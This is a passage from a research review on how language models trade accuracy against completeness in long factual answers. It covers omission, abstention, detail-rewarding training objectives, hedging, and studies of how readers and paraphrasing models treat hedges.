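| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 | 61.5 → 71.8 | Not reported |

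Accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points. Recall fell for all three Qwen models, though distillation recovered part of the loss. Recall rose for Llama, which, unlike Qwen, had to be trained to write out its reasoning first.

According to the paper's introduction, the method improves accuracy "without compromising overall informativeness", but the appendix reports a moderate drop in recall. The actual loss is probably larger, because recall ignores correct claims beyond *K*.

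The drop in length suggests a much larger loss of correct claims. Qwen3-8B's answers shrank to 37% of their original length, while the share of claims that were correct rose from about 60% to 70%. If the number of claims per word stayed the same, the shorter answers contained only about 43% as many correct claims as the originals. To contain as many, they would need about 2.7 times as many correct claims per word. Some of the deleted text was probably filler, so the real loss may be smaller. The claim that the shorter answers preserve informativeness is fair if an answer needs only about *K* correct facts, but it is unlikely to hold for readers who want everything the original answer got right.

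The labels and the revised answers work best together. Qwen3-14B's average F1@K was 67.5 before training and 73.1 after full training. It reached 69.7 after training on the revised answers without labels, and 68.0 after training on the original answers with labels.

Declining whole questions did far worse. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain when it was likely to be wrong cut its F1@K from 65.6 to 30.2. Recall fell to 32.1, as expected, but accuracy also fell, from 60.2 to 32.5. The researchers presumably scored declined questions as zero accuracy, whereas *FActScore* leaves them out of the average. If so, and if the remaining answers were at least as accurate as before, the model declined at least 46% of the questions. The drop in accuracy therefore does not show that the remaining answers were less reliable, but it does show how much content a model loses by abstaining when nearly every question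 has an answer that is partly right.

### Rewards that pay for detail

Reinforcement learning can discourage a model from leaving out too much by rewarding detail as well as accuracy. Xilun Chen and colleagues proposed an influential reward of this kind in 2025, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*:

reward = P + λ log(1 + F) + μ × preference

Here *P* is the share of claims that are supported, *F* is the number of supported claims, and the preference term rewards an answer that a judge prefers to a reference answer. λ and μ weight the last two terms.

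The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. But in a longer answer, each claim also has less effect on *P*, so the bonus remains important. If we ignore the preference term, adding a claim raises the expected reward when its chance of being true is above about

P² / (P + λ)

For an answer that is 80% accurate, a reward for accuracy alone favours adding claims that are at least 80% likely to be true. With λ = 0.1, the bonus lowers this threshold to about 71%, whatever the answer's length, so the model loses less reward by including moderately doubtful claims.

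*Only Say What You Know* tests this reward on the same five sets of questions. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 62.7 to 64.9 and its recall from 79.9 to 81.1. Llama 3.1 8B's recall rose from 67.7 to 80.6, while its accuracy hardly changed. Across the five models tested, accuracy changed by no more than about two points in either direction. The reward largely prevented a loss of content but did little to reduce errors.

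A bonus for detail does not distinguish important facts from trivial ones. Wang and colleagues instead reward answers for covering a checklist of points for each question. Two language models each draft a checklist, and a third merges the drafts. Each point is either required or optional. The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer, plus up to 0.2 for optional points if the answer includes every required one. One of their rewards gives half its weight to coverage and half to whether every sentence in the answer has support.

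The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three of the four sets of questions.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 0.48 | 16 |
| Support only | 55% | 0.43 | 13 |
| Support, detail bonus and preference | 41% | 0.55 | 21 |
| Support and checklist | 34% | 0.63 | 24 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 36% | 0.65 | 27 |
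| Checklist only | 13% | 0.71 | 38 |

The table leaves out biographies written without source documents, where one result looks like a measurement error. On those biographies, the untrained model covered 39% of the checklist, while every trained version covered less than 5%, even the one trained only for coverage. Including them makes the detail bonus appear to reduce average coverage from 0.459 to 0.418, although coverage rose on the other three sets.

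Rewarding support alone produced the most answers without an unsupported sentence, partly because the answers were shorter. If errors were independent, the figures would imply that about 95% of claims had support with this reward, and about 96% with the reward that combines support, checklist and preference. These estimates are rough because errors tend to cluster, but they suggest that the two rewards made individual claims about equally reliable, although coverage was 0.43 with support alone and 0.65 with the combined reward.

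The rewards are easier to compare on a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, because three of them led to about the same level of support, with every sentence supported in 50–51% of answers. The reward for support and checklist coverage raised coverage from 0.36 before training to 0.46. The other two, one for support alone and one with the detail bonus, lowered it to 0.16 and 0.22. The paper's summary and detailed tables disagree about which figure belongs to which reward, so it is unclear whether the bonus helped this model. Either way, models can reach the same level of support while giving very different amounts of relevant information.

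Two of the three sets in the table supply documents, so a model can cover more points by using more of the supplied text. The third, LongFact, is closer to a request for facts from memory. On LongFact, the combined reward for support, checklist and preference raised the share of fully supported answers from 17% to 22% and coverage from 0.25 to 0.33. These gains are smaller than those on the other two sets, but accuracy and coverage both improved without hedges.

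A checklist of everything a good answer needs can also encourage guessing, since it may include facts the model does not know. Li and colleagues avoid this by building the checklist from the model's own knowledge. They sample eight answers from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the important ones with support. The reward for recall is then

consistent facts / (consistent + contradicted + missing facts)

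where each fact on the list counts as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. A second term rewards accuracy on the facts the answer attempts, and a third, a separate model's estimate of truthfulness, covers claims that are not on the list. Li and colleagues report that this combination gave a better balance of precision and recall than rewards based on factual precision, which consistently lowered recall. It encourages the model to state what it can already get right, which is also what a good hedging method should preserve.

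### Hedging and its alternatives at the same accuracy

None of these studies includes hedged long answers in its comparisons. Jiang and colleagues come closest by comparing vaguer answers with declining to answer, using the same 100 sampled answers to measure uncertainty. They match a system that declines a given percentage of questions with one whose claims cover the same percentage of sampled answers on average. Vaguer answers were far more accurate on SimpleQA, and their accuracy improved more steadily on Natural Questions. But the two percentages measure different things, so the test does not show which method loses less information at the same accuracy.

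We can only compare omission and hedging across separate experiments. In *LoGU*, models lost up to 45% of their correct claims, depending on the questions, and in one case lost none. The estimate above for Qwen3-8B is a loss of about 57%. These figures do not show that hedging preserves more correct claims, because the models and questions differ and the 57% figure is much less certain. *LoGU* also removes many claims without replacing them with hedges.

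An example with invented numbers shows what a direct comparison would need to count. Suppose a model writes about ten people. For each person, it has a 60% chance of getting the exact date of birth right and a 90% chance of getting the year right.

| Treatment | Statements without a hedge | Statements with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Assert the exact date | 6 right dates, 4 wrong | None |
| Qualify the exact date | None | 6 right dates, 4 wrong |
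| Give only the year | 9 right years, 1 wrong | None |
| Omit the date | None | None |
| Give the year and hedge the day | 9 right years, 1 wrong | 6 right days, 4 wrong |

If unhedged statements must be 90% accurate, giving only the year is better than omitting the date because it leaves nine correct statements instead of none. Hedging the exact date keeps more detail, but the reader can't tell that the year is more reliable than the day. "She was born in 1974, probably on 12 March" states the year firmly and gives the day as a guess. An answer can therefore combine vagueness and hedging, at least for facts such as dates and places that have a natural broader form. Useful broader versions of claims such as "She led an expedition to Svalbard" are harder to find.

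The labelled reasoning in *Only Say What You Know* would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could use the same labels to write one answer that omits the doubtful claims, one that makes them vaguer and one that hedges them. They would also need a different way of grading, because under the instructions that Jiang and colleagues used, a wrong answer counts as wrong even if it is hedged. If a woman studied elsewhere in Norway, "She probably studied in Oslo" would score no better than "She studied in Oslo", while "She studied in Norway" would get full marks.

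## What hedged answers do for readers

Automatic scores cannot measure whether readers notice a hedge or how they respond to it. One reader of a biography might look up a date marked as uncertain, while another might lose confidence in the whole biography. Few studies of readers use long factual answers, and none of the main ones that do measured how complete readers found the hedged answers.

### Ratings of helpfulness

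Yang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to express uncertainty and had three students rate answers to 100 questions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for fluency. The students had computer science degrees and were not involved in the project. They rated four versions: the original answers, answers to a prompt that asked for uncertainty, and answers from models trained with target hedge ratios of 20% and 60%.

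The students found the 20% version the most helpful and only slightly less fluent than the original answers. They rated the 60% version noticeably lower on both. An answer at 60% has three hedges for every two true claims, so the result is evidence against very heavy hedging, but it doesn't show where between 20% and 60% the answers start to get worse.

These ratings are weak evidence about ordinary readers. The students saw each claim already highlighted as correct, incorrect or uncertain, so a false birth date could not mislead them. They were also instructed that expressing uncertainty is generally better than giving incorrect information on important points.

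The ratings are also a poor measure of completeness. The students were told to judge the proportions of correct, incorrect and uncertain information, and an answer with 5 correct claims and 1 hedge has the same proportions as one with 25 correct claims and 5 hedges. Mistral's biographies had 31% fewer correct claims after training, but a rating based on proportions could still go up. The highlighting also didn't show whether the model could have stated a hedged fact correctly, so a misplaced hedge looked the same as a justified one.

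The students commented that a suitable hedge can draw attention to essential information the model lacks, such as a person's date of birth. This favours hedging over silent omission, but the ratings do not test the comparison because none of the four versions simply deleted the doubtful claims.

### Confidence that readers take from the text

Band and colleagues tested whether hedges give readers an appropriate level of confidence in an answer. Crowdworkers read paragraphs from three versions of Llama 2 7B answering 1,008 quiz questions. They had to ignore what they already knew, decide which answer the paragraph favoured, and state how confident the paragraph made them. They also had the true answer so they could record whether the favoured answer was right.

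| Model | Readers' accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for factuality, without hedges | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage of calibration training | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Full calibration training | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers found the right answer about as often in the hedged paragraphs as in the unhedged ones, so the hedges did not hide the main fact. Readers' confidence was also much closer to their accuracy with the hedged paragraphs, while they were certain every time they read an unhedged one.

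The crowdworkers were unusually careful readers. Band and colleagues gave a short test to 117 people and a test of about an hour to the 32 who passed, then hired the best 15. They later removed the work of five whose judgments no longer agreed well with those of Claude 2.0, the language model that simulated a reader elsewhere in the study. They told the remaining ten to take the text literally, and many of its hedges were percentages. The experiment therefore shows that careful people can extract calibrated confidence from a paragraph, but it does not show that most readers will do so.

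Even after this selection, human and simulated readers often came away from the same text with different levels of confidence. For the fully trained model, the correlation between them was 0.63. The results for biographies and the other question sets come only from simulated readers, so they may not hold for human readers. The human test also covered only one fact per paragraph and did not measure how readers judged the other claims.

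### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In ordinary use, people decide for themselves how much weight to give a hedge. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, studied 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, like the one in the title, made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Their answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The training data in *LoGU* contain both kinds, so some of the resulting hedges may influence readers more than others.

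*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the 2024 result as a drop in acceptance with no gain in accuracy, but the 2024 abstract reports that first-person hedges did improve accuracy. The 2026 paper's own experiment, from September, suggests that either outcome is possible, depending on which statements are hedged.

The experiment uses a puzzle, not long factual answers. A person describes the pieces of a pattern to GPT-4.1, which picks matching pieces from a set of 24 and reports what it did. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the person's side and decided whether to accept each move. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 41 to 43 people. All the groups saw the same moves, but each group saw different information with them. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

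| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a description of the piece helped even without a hedge, because participants knew which piece the person had asked for. Someone reading about Brekke has nothing similar to check against, so more detail may not make a claim easier to judge.

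For the third group, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. This group distinguished right from wrong moves about as well as participants who could see the board.

A real system must place hedges without access to the correct moves. In the fourth group, hedges appeared wherever GPT-4.1's stated beliefs were spread widely enough over the possible pieces. Of the 42 hedges, 29 (69%) fell on wrong moves, hardly better than the roughly 64% expected from random hedging.

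| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Correct, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Correct, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The drop from 87% to 49% is the best available estimate of how a misplaced hedge affects acceptance of a correct move, but it rests on only 13 moves and the researchers did not test its significance. The drop on wrong moves, from 57% to 41%, was not significant. If we take both figures at face value, the 42 hedges stopped participants from accepting about five wrong moves and about five correct ones, so hedges placed this poorly made people more cautious but no better at telling correct moves from wrong ones.

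Even a well-placed hedge may not help readers who can't resolve the doubt. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. A reader who learns that Brekke's birth date is doubtful still has to look it up.

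### Showing doubt through the interface

In *U-Lens*, a July 2026 paper about an interface of the same name, Mei, Liu and colleagues studied how people decide what to check. They first asked 12 regular users of language models to read three long answers each, highlight anything that seemed uncertain, and explain what they would do about it.

Participants were often suspicious of exact dates, numbers, names and titles, even though the answers did not mark them as doubtful. They usually wanted to search for these details, which seemed easy to check, but preferred to ask the model to explain vague statements. They were willing to leave minor points unresolved, and one described keeping a doubtful point "in mind as uncertain" without investigating it.

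These reactions suggest that a qualified claim suits how people check facts, because it gives them something specific to search for. They also suggest that marking every doubtful detail equally would not help much. Participants wanted the points most worth checking to appear first, with more information available on request.

U-Lens leaves the wording of the answer alone and highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as parts that may contradict each other. A side panel ranks these points, and selecting one opens a card that explains the concern and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source or asking the model to clarify. To rank individual claims and passages, a statistical model uses signals recorded as the language model writes to estimate whether each has factual support.

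Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They prepared AI-written background material for a teammate and could make only a limited number of checks, so they had to choose which statements to verify. With U-Lens, they verified claims more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the task less demanding.

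Both displays used the same statistical model to score sentences, so the advantage probably came largely from how U-Lens divided, ranked and explained the doubtful points. The study doesn't show that an interface works better than hedges in the text, because neither display used hedged wording. It also compared the displays only as a whole, so it can't separate the benefit of the ranking from that of the explanations.

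An interface like this avoids the loss of coverage that *LoGU* caused because it keeps every true claim in the answer. It also keeps every false claim, worded as firmly as before, so the teammate won't see any warnings if they receive only the plain text.

### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

Hedges in the wording stay in the text when someone copies it, but they may be lost if another language model summarises or rephrases it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (June 2026) measured how often such rewriting changes the certainty of a statement. In one example, a radiology report mentions a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but a model's paraphrase gives it as the cause.

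Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain. To check these judgments, the researchers had 129 people compare pairs from a sample of 240 pairs. People often disagreed with one another, but the model's judgments were closer to their average than a typical person's were.

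| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing scientific findings | 38–64% |
| Rewriting scientific findings as news | 44–75% |
| Paraphrasing radiology sentences | 24–38% |
| Simplifying radiology sentences for patients | 13–27% |

Most of the models made statements more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. Hedged statements were especially likely to be made more certain, and four of the five models did this to 50–75% of the scientific statements that were originally least certain.

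Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

On average, instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%, and of altered news versions from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes weakened statements about as often as they strengthened them.

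The effect may be smaller in whole documents. In initial tests, the models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences in radiology reports. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated this version of the measure as thoroughly, and they did not test biographies or study how the changes affected readers' decisions.

If a model drops a "probably" when rewriting text, the effect is the same as if the reader had ignored the word, so rewriting is riskier for qualified claims than for admitted gaps. Using the illustrative values from the discussion of theory, if rewriting removes half of these hedges, a qualified claim needs about a 70% chance of being true to be worth including, instead of 33%.

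### What a misplaced hedge costs

If an answer says it doesn't know a fact it could have stated correctly, the reader loses the whole fact, and a count of the correct claims still asserted captures that loss. Adding "probably" to a correct claim takes away only part of its value to the reader. In the puzzle experiment, where the hedged messages still described the chosen piece, misplaced hedges reduced acceptance of correct moves by about 44%.

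Automatic scores do not capture such a partial loss. They either leave hedged claims out of the count, which treats the fact as completely lost, or strip the hedge before checking, which treats it as fully kept. In the earlier example, where two of an answer's 12 correct claims were hedged by mistake, the first method counts 10 correct claims and the second counts 12. If readers of long answers reacted as the puzzle participants did, the answer would be worth about 11 correct claims to them. This is only a rough illustration because it rests on so few moves and the tasks are so different.

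Coverage scores also don't measure how hedges affect the way readers treat the rest of the answer. In the puzzle experiment, participants accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often when the model hedged other moves. The difference may be due to chance, but it is consistent with people treating the absence of a hedge as a sign of reliability.

Readers also lose time checking hedged facts that the model could have stated correctly. On LongFact, about 45% of the hedges that Yang and colleagues could test in the trained Mistral's answers were on such facts. A reader who looked up five hedged points would check two or three of these, though checking hedged points is still more efficient than checking claims at random.
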